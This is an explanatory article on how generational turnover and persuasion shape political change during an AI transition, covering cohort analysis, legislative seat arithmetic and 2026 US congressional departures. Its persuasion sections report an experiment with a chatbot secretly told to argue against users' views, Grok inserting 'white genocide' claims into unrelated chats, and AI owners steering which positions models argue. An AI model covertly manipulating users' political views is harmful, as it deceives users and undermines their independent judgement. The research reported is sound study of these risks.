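# Generational turnover as a brake on political change in an AI transition

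## How the replacement of people slows and drives political change

Generational turnover is the gradual replacement of the members of a population or an institution by newcomers. Old voters die and young people reach voting age, legislators retire or lose their seats, and new judges and civil servants replace those who leave. Over a few decades, an electorate or a parliament can reverse its position on a question even though hardly any of its members changed their minds. Existing members can delay changes they dislike until they are replaced, but their successors may bring new views and undo earlier decisions. Both effects matter for how political power might shift if artificial intelligence (AI) took over most of the work that people now do, including the work of government.

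A cohort is a set of people who were born, or who entered an institution, in the same period, such as Americans born in the 1950s or legislators who first took their seats after a particular election. A group's average view can change through cohort replacement, when newcomers hold different views from the people who leave, or through conversion, when existing members change their minds or their behaviour. The turnover rate, which is the share of the group that newcomers replace in a year or an election cycle, limits how fast replacement can change the average. Suppose newcomers replace 2 per cent of an electorate each year, and support for a policy is 30 points higher among them than among those who leave. Support then rises by 0.6 points a year, or 6 points in a decade, even if nobody changes their mind.

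Korey (2016), in *Longitudinal Analysis*, uses the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to trace a simple case, the decline in daily newspaper reading. About two-thirds of respondents read a newspaper every day in 1972, but only about a quarter did in 2014. Some people gave up the habit, especially baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964). But each cohort read less than the one before it, and these differences were much larger than the changes within cohorts. Most of the decline therefore came from replacement, as older readers died and younger people who had never taken up the habit took their place.

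### Origins of the idea

Writers speculated about the political effects of the human life span long before anyone could measure them. *The Problem of Generations* (Mannheim 1928), which later researchers treat as a founding text, recounts two such speculations. The philosopher David Hume imagined people who succeeded one another like butterflies, with the whole older generation vanishing as the new one appeared. Each generation could then choose its own form of government without regard to its ancestors. Real generations overlap, and Hume thought this was why people find it necessary to preserve continuity in government. Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher, supposed that longer lives would slow progress and shorter ones would speed it up, because the old would restrain it for a longer or shorter time. He saw some value in this restraint, since progress that ran too fast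 might turn shallow.

Mannheim, a sociologist, found this kind of reasoning too mechanical. He argued that birth and death alone explain little about society, and that a generation matters because its members meet the same events at the same stage of life. In the main part of the essay, later reprinted in English as *The Sociological Problem of Generations*, he asks what social life would be like if one generation lived for ever and none followed. Nobody in such a society would come to its culture as a newcomer. In real societies new people keep encountering the culture for the first time, which Mannheim calls "fresh contact". Emigrants also make fresh contact with a culture, but less radically, because they bring an earlier life with them. People born into a society select anew from what they inherit, and the death of the old allows society to forget what is no longer useful. Mannheim expected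 that without these two processes, any basic attitude that took hold would probably persist, unless the immortals had minds elastic enough to start afresh whenever conditions changed.

The demographer Norman Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, a reprint of a 1965 article, argued that society outlives its members through "demographic metabolism", above all the yearly arrival of a new birth cohort. He attributed the differences between successive cohorts to their schooling, their peers and the history they live through. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, take Ryder's crucial insight to be that the make-up of a society can change without any individual changing. Ryder distinguished changes *of* individuals (replacement) from changes *in* individuals (conversion).

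### Why views formed in youth are thought to last

Cohort replacement changes politics only if people keep much of what they absorbed when young. Mannheim argued that early impressions settle into a "natural view of the world", through which people interpret all later experience. Even people who spend their lives rejecting that view still define themselves against it. He thought real questioning begins at about seventeen, so people who live through an upheaval at that age are still forming their attitudes, while older people hold to the new outlook they adopted in their own youth.

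Krosnick and Alwin's *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* examines two hypotheses about how openness to attitude change varies with age, using American election surveys conducted between 1956 and 1980. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people are highly open to attitude change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then openness drops steeply and stays low. According to the increasing persistence hypothesis, resistance to change grows gradually throughout life. If the impressionable years hypothesis is right, an official of 45 is about as hard to persuade as one of 75, and an institution's average age is a poor guide to how hard its members are to persuade. If resistance keeps growing, longer tenures make an institution's members steadily harder to persuade as well as slower to be replaced.

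*The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting* (Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach, 2021) estimates how much political events at each age affect a voter's party preference. Its model treats that preference as a running tally of impressions from political events, and uses presidential approval ratings to measure those events. The model was fitted to 215,693 survey responses from the elections of 1960 to 2016. Events between the ages of 14 and 24 counted most, and a generation's preferred party was largely fixed by 40. White voters born in 1952, who grew up under Kennedy and Johnson, were consistently 5 to 10 points more likely to back Democratic presidential candidates than those born in 1968. The pattern was strongest among white voters outside the South and relatively weak among minorities.

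One possible mechanism is that young people have fewer existing opinions for a new one to compete with. Keskintürk (2026) proposed this in *Generational Imprinting* and tested it on white Americans' attitudes to the police before and after the killing of George Floyd in 2020. Younger respondents turned strongly against the police, while older ones changed less and tended to return to their earlier views. But nearly all of the lasting change came from young Democrats and Independents. The event left a cohort divided, much as Mannheim had described the youth of the early nineteenth century splitting into romantic conservatives and liberal rationalists. This makes political forecasting harder, because a cohort's average view may be a poor guide to which part of it will end up in office.

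There is also evidence that early views can fade. Davis (2002), in *Did Growing Up In The 1960's Leave a Permanent Mark on Attitudes*, compares the theory to tree rings, in which a hard year leaves a permanent mark, and says earlier tests of it had mixed results. One of them, by Weil in 1987, followed West Germans who had turned 21 between 1933 and 1949. They began less favourable to democracy than other cohorts, as the theory predicts, but the gap shrank over time. Popular ideas about generations are also unreliable. Davis looked at 28 survey questions and found that Americans who turned 16 in the supposedly conservative 1950s gave more liberal answers than their immediate predecessors on 26 of them. Studies that interview the same people repeatedly can better test how stable adults' views are.

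### Age, period and cohort

When a survey finds that older people hold different views from younger ones, the reason may be an age, period or cohort effect. An age effect comes with growing older, whatever the year. A period effect comes from events or conditions at the time of the survey, such as a war or a recession, that affect people of all ages. A cohort effect comes from having grown up at a particular time. Predictions about political change depend on which effect is at work. Ghitza and colleagues recount that researchers long argued over why older Americans leaned Republican. If ageing makes people conservative, today's young voters will move the same way and replacement will change little. If older people lean Republican because of what they lived through when young, the electorate will change as they die.

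Unfortunately nobody can fully separate the three effects from data alone. The obstacle is an identity:

age = year of observation − year of birth.

Anyone who knows two of these numbers knows the third, so it is impossible to vary one while holding the other two constant. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, gives a worked example. Suppose that some outcome rises by one unit for each year of age, one for each calendar year and one for each later year of birth:

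outcome = age + period + cohort.

Replacing age with (period − cohort) turns the right-hand side into 2 × period. A world with three separate effects therefore produces exactly the same data as a world with a period effect twice as large and no age or cohort effect. One can add any amount to the age and cohort slopes and subtract it from the period slope, and the fit will be identical, however much data one collects. Fosse and Winship (2019) show in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that the common shortcuts measure combinations of these slopes. A survey taken in a single year yields the age slope minus the cohort slope, and a study that follows a single cohort yields the age slope plus the period slope.

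The difficulty concerns only straight-line trends. Researchers can still detect bends and sudden jumps, and they can make progress by measuring the causes that a date stands in for, as Ghitza and colleagues did when they used presidential approval in place of birth year. They started from the finding that the peaks and valleys in white voters' preferences across the five elections from 2000 to 2016 lined up when plotted by year of birth, but formed no common shape when plotted by age. Ryder had little patience with attempts to isolate the three effects. Fosse and Winship report that he called the problem "a question without an answer". He preferred to describe how each cohort changes as it ages and how successive cohorts differ. That method shows that Americans' attachment to a party grows stronger within cohorts over time but falls steeply from one cohort to the next, two trends that an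 overall average would conceal.

The same problem arises inside institutions, where years of service equal the current year minus the year of entry. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026), a statistical paper on cohorts defined by entry date, recommends comparing groups, such as states or sectors, that a shock hit to different degrees. When an unmeasured shock hits every group equally, the analysis wrongly counts its effect as a difference between cohorts. AI could well be such a shock. If every ministry adopted it in the same few years, it would be hard to tell afterwards whether officials had changed because of the new tools or because different kinds of people had joined.

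### The double role of turnover

Political change slows when it has to wait for new office-holders and voters to replace the current ones, and Comte's thought experiment describes this brake exactly. The delay ends once they have been replaced. In Ryder's account, new cohorts may threaten stability, but they also give a society the chance to transform itself. Ryder wrote, in a passage that Keskintürk quotes, that fresh cohorts bring a potential for change "without specification of its content or direction". Successors can complete a reform that incumbents blocked for twenty years, and the next generation can repeal it twenty years later.

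Two observations in Mannheim's essay point to limits on this effect. The French writer Mentré noticed that the rhythm of generations shows up far more clearly in free groupings, such as literary salons, than in institutions, which prescribe how their members behave and so prevent newcomers from showing their originality. A new judge or civil servant may think differently from a predecessor and still do much the same job. Mannheim himself observed that the young adapt to the old in a static society, but that the old become more receptive to the young as change quickens. Older people may therefore change their views faster when waiting for replacement would take too long, and the brake would then be weaker than the turnover rate suggests.

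### The arithmetic of seats

For a body with a fixed number of posts, the length of the delay follows from simple arithmetic. Let N be the number of seats and T the average number of years that a member serves. In a steady state N/T members leave each year, so a vacancy comes every T/N years. A new majority needs slightly more than N/2 vacancies, which, if departures are evenly spaced, take about

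(N/2) × (T/N) = T/2 years.

The wait for enough vacancies to change a body depends only on how long its members serve. A large body has more frequent vacancies than a small one, but it needs proportionally more of them.

A hypothetical regulatory commission has 15 seats, and its members serve 12 years on average, so a seat opens every 0.8 years (roughly ten months). Eight newcomers make a majority, and eight vacancies take 6.4 years, close to the 6 years the formula gives.

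This is a best case for the newcomers. If departures come at random, some recent arrivals leave before the veterans do, and the wait until half the original members have gone rises to about 0.69T, or 8.3 years for the commission. The formula also assumes that every vacancy goes to someone with the new view. If only a share q of vacancies do, and no veteran already holds that view, it takes T/(2q) years to reach half the seats even with evenly spaced departures. That is 8 years when q is three-quarters and 12 when q is one half. If q is below one half, the new view never reaches half the seats. But if the commission is already split eight to seven, one departure from the majority side can be enough to change which view prevails.

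### AI owners and the two questions

AI owners are the people and companies that control the most capable AI systems and the computing power to run them. They include developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the founders and shareholders who control such companies, and the owners of the largest data centres. An AI transition is the period in which AI systems take over most of the work that people now do, including government work. Ministers now rely on officials to gather evidence, draft rules and enforce them, and any of those officials can object, stall or resign. In an AI transition, much of that work would pass to systems that a few companies supply and can modify. A larger share of income might also go to the systems' owners instead of to wage earners.

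Slow replacement of people could delay a shift of power toward AI owners wherever the shift requires a law, a court ruling or a contract from people who formed their views before the technology existed and do not change them. Those same people could be just as slow to adopt limits on AI owners. Slow replacement would not delay shifts of power that happen without an official decision. Its effect also depends heavily on how long the transition takes. A five-year transition would end before the hypothetical commission had a new majority, while a thirty-year transition would allow more than two complete changes of membership.

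Later replacement could reverse such a shift only if the newcomers wanted something different and the offices they entered still had enough power over AI owners to bring it about. If either condition failed permanently, the result would be lock-in, a state in which some feature of society is very unlikely to change for a very long time. Mannheim's account of youth gives a reason to doubt that the newcomers would want to reverse the shift. People who had grown up with AI systems doing the work of government might see this arrangement as natural, and only their elders would remember anything else.

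## Voters: opinion change by replacement and by persuasion

Polling organisations have put the same questions to samples of voters for decades, so researchers can estimate how much of a change in public opinion came from replacement and how much from conversion. Let r be the electorate's yearly turnover rate. Let E be the average view of the people who enter, such as the percentage who support a policy, and let X be the average view of those who leave, mostly by dying. Let D be the average change over the year among everyone who stays. The average view of the whole electorate then changes by

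r(E − X) + (1 − r)D.

The first term is cohort replacement and the second is conversion. If S is the stayers' average at the start of the year, the electorate's average begins at rX + (1 − r)S and ends at rE + (1 − r)(S + D). Subtracting the starting average from the ending average gives the formula.

With r at 2 per cent, E at 60, X at 30 and D at zero, support rises by 0.6 points a year, so a shift of 20 points takes about 33 years. The real wait would probably be longer, because the gap in support between entrants and leavers shrinks as the most opposed cohorts die out.

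Even a little conversion shortens this wait a great deal, because it acts on the 98 per cent of voters who stay:

| D (points a year) | Total change (points a year) | Time for a 20-point shift | Share due to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 33 years | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 18 years | 55% |
| 1 | 1.58 | 13 years | 38% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 8 years | 23% |

A gain of 0.61 points a year among stayers adds as much as replacement does, and a loss of the same size cancels the effect of replacement. D is also a net figure. If 5 per cent of stayers start supporting the policy and 4 per cent stop, D is one point, the same as if 1 per cent started and nobody stopped. D can therefore be zero even when many people change their minds.

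Roughly 4 million Americans turn 18 each year and 3 million adults die, in an electorate of about 240 million eligible voters, so the turnover rate r is between 1.3 and 1.7 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, the 30-point gap in the example produces 0.45 points of change a year, and a 20-point shift takes 44 years. During a five-year AI transition, newcomers would replace only 7 or 8 per cent of the electorate, and opinion would move by little more than 2 points. Young Americans also vote less often than older ones, so election results would lag further behind.

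### How often adults change their minds for good

Generational turnover among voters is a strong brake on political change only if opinion change by persuasion is close to zero. Surveys that question new people each time can track a cohort's average opinion, but they cannot show which individuals changed their minds or whether the change lasted. Panel surveys can show both because they question the same people repeatedly.

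Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used panels to compare two accounts of how a person answers the same question year after year. In the "active updating" account, people adjust their last answer, and the adjustment lasts until something else changes it. In the "settled dispositions" account, each person has a fixed tendency acquired early in life. Current events may push an answer away from that tendency, but later answers return to it.

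It takes at least three interviews to tell these accounts apart. If views are settled, the first and second answers are equally good guides to the third, because both are noisy readings of the same tendency. If people update, the second answer is the better guide, since it already includes whatever changed after the first. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted the third answer, y₃, from the first two:

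predicted y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁].

In this equation, α is a constant, β measures how consistently people answer, and φ is the weight on the second answer. A φ of 0.5 means views are settled, and values closer to 1 are stronger evidence that people update.

They estimated φ for 183 attitudes and behaviours in the General Social Survey, whose panels interviewed the same American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating on 75 items, about 40 per cent, and most of the 183 estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the switchers, or 129 people, would have given their new answer again at the third interview,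 but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change on this question, which had a higher φ than three-quarters of the others.

On most items, fewer than 1 per cent of people made a lasting change in two years, and the share was never above 5 per cent. Even if a full 1 per cent moved in the same direction on a yes-or-no question, D would be half a point a year, slightly less than replacement contributes in the worked example. Some people will have moved in opposite directions, so the true figure is probably lower.

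The results also give only limited support to the impressionable years hypothesis. Of the 108 items with some updating, 86 showed no consistent difference between younger and older adults. Younger adults fairly consistently updated more on 14 items, and older adults on eight. After age 30, there was no evidence that people updated how liberal or conservative they considered themselves. An electorate with many 70-year-olds may therefore be hardly more resistant to persuasion than one with many 45-year-olds.

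Two features of the method could make people look more settled than they are. Careless answers look just like temporary changes of mind, which pulls φ towards 0.5. If everybody moves the same distance in the same direction, the constant α absorbs the movement and φ does not reflect it. The second problem matters more for measuring the brake, because D is an average movement. American opinion on abortion seems to have moved partly in this way. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds minimal differences between generations but larger ones between survey years. Views became more conservative during Reagan's presidency, became more liberal in the 1990s, turned sharply conservative around the end of that decade and have since drifted back. When generations hardly differ, E and X are nearly equal and replacement contributes almost nothing.

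Vaisey and Kiley (2021) partly address this problem in a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed the same 183 items separately for each panel, which gave 536 data sets. They fitted six models to each set, some with updating and some without, and compared how well the best of each kind explained all three answers. The models with settled dispositions did better in 71 per cent of cases and those with updating in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. A much stricter model, in which nobody updates and the average answer does not move, fitted 83 per cent of the data sets acceptably and 53 per cent well. On most questions, then, they found little sign of lasting individual change or a shared shift over four years.

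Owning a gun, going to a bar and reading a newspaper were the only items that favoured updating in every panel. Yet replacement caused most of the long decline in daily newspaper reading. Both findings can be true because the test detects any lasting change in individuals, even when the people who take up a habit largely offset those who drop it.

Changes too rare to matter in a four-year panel can add up over a voter's life. If 1 per cent of a cohort makes a lasting change every two years, and different people do so each time, a fifth of the cohort will have changed after forty years. Yet studies of longer periods also attribute most change to replacement. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, examined 178 General Social Survey variables from 1975 to 2008 and inferred that replacement was by far the strongest driver of change. He found that growing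 older seldom affected attitudes.

*Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* compares several countries and tests how well each trend in opinion can be reproduced by assuming that cohorts never change their views. The assumption works better for subjects that people find hard to discuss. The paper also finds that most opinions barely moved over the period, especially in Mexico and South Africa. Replacement may therefore be the main cause of change on many issues simply because there is little other change.

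### Issues on which adults did change their minds

Older people have sometimes changed their views faster than younger ones. *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) tested the stereotype that older people's attitudes are inflexible. According to *Old Dogs, New Opinions* (Conner, 2008), the study analysed the answers of 46,510 American adults between 1972 and 2004, on subjects such as women, black Americans, divorce and the civil rights of unpopular groups. On most measures, people aged 60 and over shifted towards liberal views faster than people under 40. On free speech for unpopular groups, the older group became more tolerant while the younger group became less so.

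Most of the people who were over 60 in 1972 had died by 2004, so part of this change was replacement within the age group. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Granny Goes Left* (2008), the researchers statistically separated out that part to concentrate on changes of mind. People over 60 were nearly three times as likely as those under 40 to have switched from blaming black Americans' problems on individual failings to blaming discrimination. They had started out far more conservative, though, and many stayed to the right of the young. But both age groups became more conservative about premarital sex and divorce.

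These results may be compatible with those of Kiley and Vaisey. Danigelis and colleagues studied three decades in which attitudes to race and gender changed greatly, whereas the panels began in 2006, when most Americans may already have settled their views on both. The panels also lasted only four years. A steady change of half a point a year would add up to only 2 points in that time, compared with 16 points over 32 years.

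Same-sex marriage is the clearest case of fast conversion. Burge (2019) reports General Social Survey figures showing that support among Americans rose from 12.4 per cent in 1988 to 29.6 per cent in 2004 and 46.4 per cent in 2010. Between 2004 and 2010, support rose by 2.8 points a year. Replacement alone could not have produced this rise. Even if every new voter had supported same-sex marriage and every voter who died had opposed it, an annual replacement rate (r) of 1.7 per cent would have added only 1.7 points a year.

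The actual gap between generations was much smaller than 100 points. The Society Pages' *same sex different attitudes* reports that 51 per cent of Millennials (born after 1980) supported same-sex marriage in 2003, against 17 per cent of the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945). If those two groups represent the people entering and leaving the electorate, replacement added about 0.6 points of support a year. Over the following decade, support also rose within each group, to 70 per cent of Millennials and 31 per cent of the Silent Generation, or by 1.9 and 1.4 points a year. Conversion was therefore two or three times as large as replacement, although part of the Millennial rise came from younger members of that generation reaching adulthood. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) used interviews with the same people between 2008 and 2016 and also judged the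 shift too rapid for replacement alone to explain.

The speed of this change surprised experts. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld calls the issue an important outlier in a country whose attitudes are generally stable, and notes that many scholars had until recently assumed the opposition was insurmountable. A forecast based on turnover alone would have been wrong in the same way.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why so many people changed their minds so quickly. The Society Pages article describes a March 2013 poll in which about a third of those who had changed their minds said that they had come to know someone who was gay. Kiley and Vaisey point to political leaders, because Barack Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour during their panels, and some Republicans followed. They found updating on all six of their questions about gay rights. Support for legalising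 marijuana also grew considerably in these years, but there they found only weak updating and concluded that replacement accounted for most of the change. The contrast suggests that adults are most likely to change their minds when an issue is prominent and well-known politicians visibly change sides, though two issues are limited evidence.

Studies disagree about whether conversion narrows the gap between generations. Danigelis and colleagues found older people catching up on many subjects, while support for same-sex marriage rose at roughly similar rates in each American generation. *Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders* describes research from New Zealand in which older people changed their views on same-sex relationships more slowly than younger people. Where this happens, conversion widens the gap E − X and so also speeds up later opinion change through replacement.

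### Whether AI can speed up conversion

AI systems that talk to voters could in principle make fast conversion much more common. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how persuasive such systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group talked with an AI system about a non-political topic.

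The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, 4.6 fewer than the AI systems. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This training narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

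The AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made them write at human length and speed. An unrestricted system wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Conversations with more checkable factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers with charity fundraising experience.

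In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that seven leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

How long such effects last matters more for the pace of political change. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from their first three experiments rate the same policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. Most of the change was therefore the temporary kind that Kiley and Vaisey describe,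 in which people return to their earlier views. But the remaining 1.9 points still equal about three years of generational replacement at the worked example's rate of 0.6 points a year.

These experiments paid people to sit through a political conversation, which few voters do by choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified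 chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because AI developers have shown an interest in it. A non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The researchers thought companies were more likely to steer users towards such a policy than to influence their views on a subject such as abortion, where companies have no evident stake. Few Americans hold firm views on basic income, so their opinions should also have been easy to move.

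Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. A broader scale of three questions showed a tiny but statistically significant effect. A single open conversation shifted support by 21 points, measured immediately afterwards.

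The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people. After five weeks, only a third of its group had encountered the subject at all. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, but 40 per cent of the group had still not seen the argument by the end. Those who did see it usually read a couple of sentences in a conversation about something else. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. The effect also did not grow over the eight weeks, so scaling it up to a full year would be a mistake.

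Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Its owner could make it argue more forcefully, but more people would then notice the bias. In an extreme case in May 2025, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics, which quickly attracted press attention.

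Velez and colleagues did not measure how long the 21-point effect lasted. In a side experiment, they had a chatbot defend social media to people they had asked to discuss it, and about 60 per cent of that chatbot's effect remained three weeks later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, about 15 per cent of the effect remained after ten months. If about 15 per cent of the 21 points also lasted, and every voter had one such conversation pushing the same way, support would rise by about 3 points, equal to five years of replacement in the worked example. If only one voter in ten had the conversation, the gain would be 0.3 points, equal to six months of replacement. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated open conversations over several years would add up or wear off.

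D also depends on whether the persuaders agree with each other. If rival campaigns use equally good AI systems, their effects may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This would give AI owners an influence over policy that no campaign could match, but they would have to use it fairly openly for it to have a large effect. Outsiders could detect it by asking a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals and comparing the answers.

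There is little sign of mass persuasion by AI so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies now have superhuman persuaders, the results should be visible outside experiments, and that they are not. That could change if more people turn to chatbots for political advice. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, but nearly 6 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

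### Chatbots that return users' beliefs to them

AI could also slow opinion change. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a possible feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Developers train language models on what people write and prefer, the models repeat those beliefs to millions of users, and developers train the next models on what these users write. Users mistake the chatbot for an independent source when it is partly repeating their own opinions, so they grow more confident without learning anything new.

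Their mathematical model contains one AI system and N − 1 human users, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements of it. The AI system combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and broadcasts the result. Each user adds the broadcast to their own evidence with a weight λ₂. Imagine that the AI system starts with one unit of unfounded confidence. Every user absorbs λ₂ of it, and the AI system takes back λ₁ times that amount from each of the N − 1 users. One trip round the loop therefore returns

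(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units. If this number is below 1, the error fades and everyone eventually learns the truth. If it is above 1, unfounded confidence multiplies on every trip until it swamps new evidence, and the group settles on a false value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Larger groups would need even less trust per person, though Qiu and colleagues caution that people may give each voice less weight as a group grows.

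They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could see all their opinions and summarised them. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. They moved a long way before they froze, so such a loop might change many people's minds quickly and then stop further change.

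The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from a public website that gave access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when the site switched to new model versions, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call this evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot is also a loose guide to what they believe, since it may change because they have found new uses for the chatbot.

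One experiment gives some reason to doubt that chatbots harden opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on conversations in which an AI system tried either to strengthen or weaken a participant's view on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. This is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop in which chatbots agree with users and make them more confident, although a few conversations intended to influence people differ from years of casual agreement.

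If the loop exists, it would affect both terms of the decomposition. Existing voters would hear their own views repeated, so D would stay near zero. New voters would form their views in conversation with systems trained on what older people had written, so E would move closer to X. Mannheim expected each generation to select anew, but new voters might do less of this if a chatbot had already made the selection. People would still die and be replaced at the usual rate, but replacement would change opinion less.

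### What turnover would do to opinion on AI

Replacement would raise support for limits on AI owners if young voters want such limits more than the oldest voters do, and lower it if they want them less. In a short transition, it would have little effect either way. At an American turnover rate of 1.5 per cent a year, a 20-point gap between entrants and leavers shifts opinion by 0.3 points a year, or 1.5 points over five years. Even a 50-point gap would shift it by less than 4 points over five years.

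Over thirty years, the 20-point gap would shift overall opinion by 9 points, enough to decide many elections. But a poll of today's young adults would be a poor guide to that shift, because most of the new voters would not yet have formed their views when it was taken. Someone who turns 18 in the twentieth year of an AI transition will have grown up entirely within it. A single poll also cannot show whether today's young people will keep their views as they age.

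Conversion could be much faster than this if AI disrupts people's lives. Apart from confidence in the executive branch, which reflected a change of president, Kiley and Vaisey found the most lasting change in confidence in banks and in people's belief that they could find a good job. Their panels spanned the 2008 financial crisis and the recession that came with it. An AI transition that threatened many people's work might well have a similar effect. Up to 5 per cent of people made lasting changes on such questions within two years. If that many people moved the same way on a yes-or-no question about AI, opinion would shift by 2.5 points a year, about eight times as fast as replacement would move it given the 20-point gap between entrants and leavers.

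## Legislators and party leaders

Legislatures turn over much faster than electorates. About 1.5 per cent of American voters are new each year, but a quarter of the members of the House of Representatives will leave in January 2027, two years after the current House took office. Even a five-year AI transition would include two or three House elections. Their effect on policy would depend on who won the vacant seats and whether the remaining members changed their votes.

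### How a seat changes hands

A member of the US Congress who retires or seeks another office leaves an open seat, meaning that no incumbent is running for it. A member who runs again must usually win a primary, in which voters choose the party's candidate, and then the general election. Where one party dominates a district, its primary effectively decides who gets the seat.

When a member of Congress dies or resigns mid-term, a House seat can be filled only by special election, while in most states the governor can appoint a temporary senator. Most voters who leave an electorate do so by dying, but few legislators die in office. Six of the 535 members, about 1 per cent, died during the Congress elected in 2024, the most in nearly 20 years according to *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction*, an Axios article by Green and Hunter (2026).

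Incumbents have an advantage over challengers because voters already know their names, donors already support them, and many of their districts lean heavily towards their party. Roll Call's *Congress’ wide age gap comes into focus* (2026) cites a CNN survey in which nearly six in ten Americans said it was a major problem that a quarter of Congress was over 70. But the political scientist James Curry told Roll Call that voters tend to re-elect older incumbents who run.

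Seniority gives members a reason to keep running. Those who stay longest are the most likely to chair committees or join the party leadership, so each term makes the next one more valuable. A district that replaces a veteran also loses the veteran's rank. Party leaders add to the pressure to stay because they influence committee posts and can use them to reward loyal members.

American leaders have much less control over nominations, because primary voters choose the candidates. Popular figures outside Congress can therefore help remove its members by backing challengers. In 2026, challengers backed by President Trump defeated Republican senators John Cornyn and Bill Cassidy in primaries. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) describes how challengers endorsed by New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, beat two House Democrats. One of them, the 32-year-old organiser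 Darializa Avila Chevalier, narrowly defeated Adriano Espaillat, who was 71 and had served five terms.

### The 2026 elections in the United States

The Associated Press (AP) found that 110 representatives and 19 senators would not return to their seats, nearly one member in four and the highest share in its records, which begin in 2013. Its report, ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026), gives most of the figures in this breakdown:

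| Reason for leaving | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Retired or could not run again | 32 | 10 |
| Ran for another office | 30 | 1 |
| Lost a primary | 11 | 2 |
| Lost the general election | 37 | 6 |
| Total | 110 | 19 |

The figure of 32 House retirements comes from subtracting the other groups from 110. De Guzman and Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Congress Is Headed for a Massive Turnover*, also counted 32 in August.

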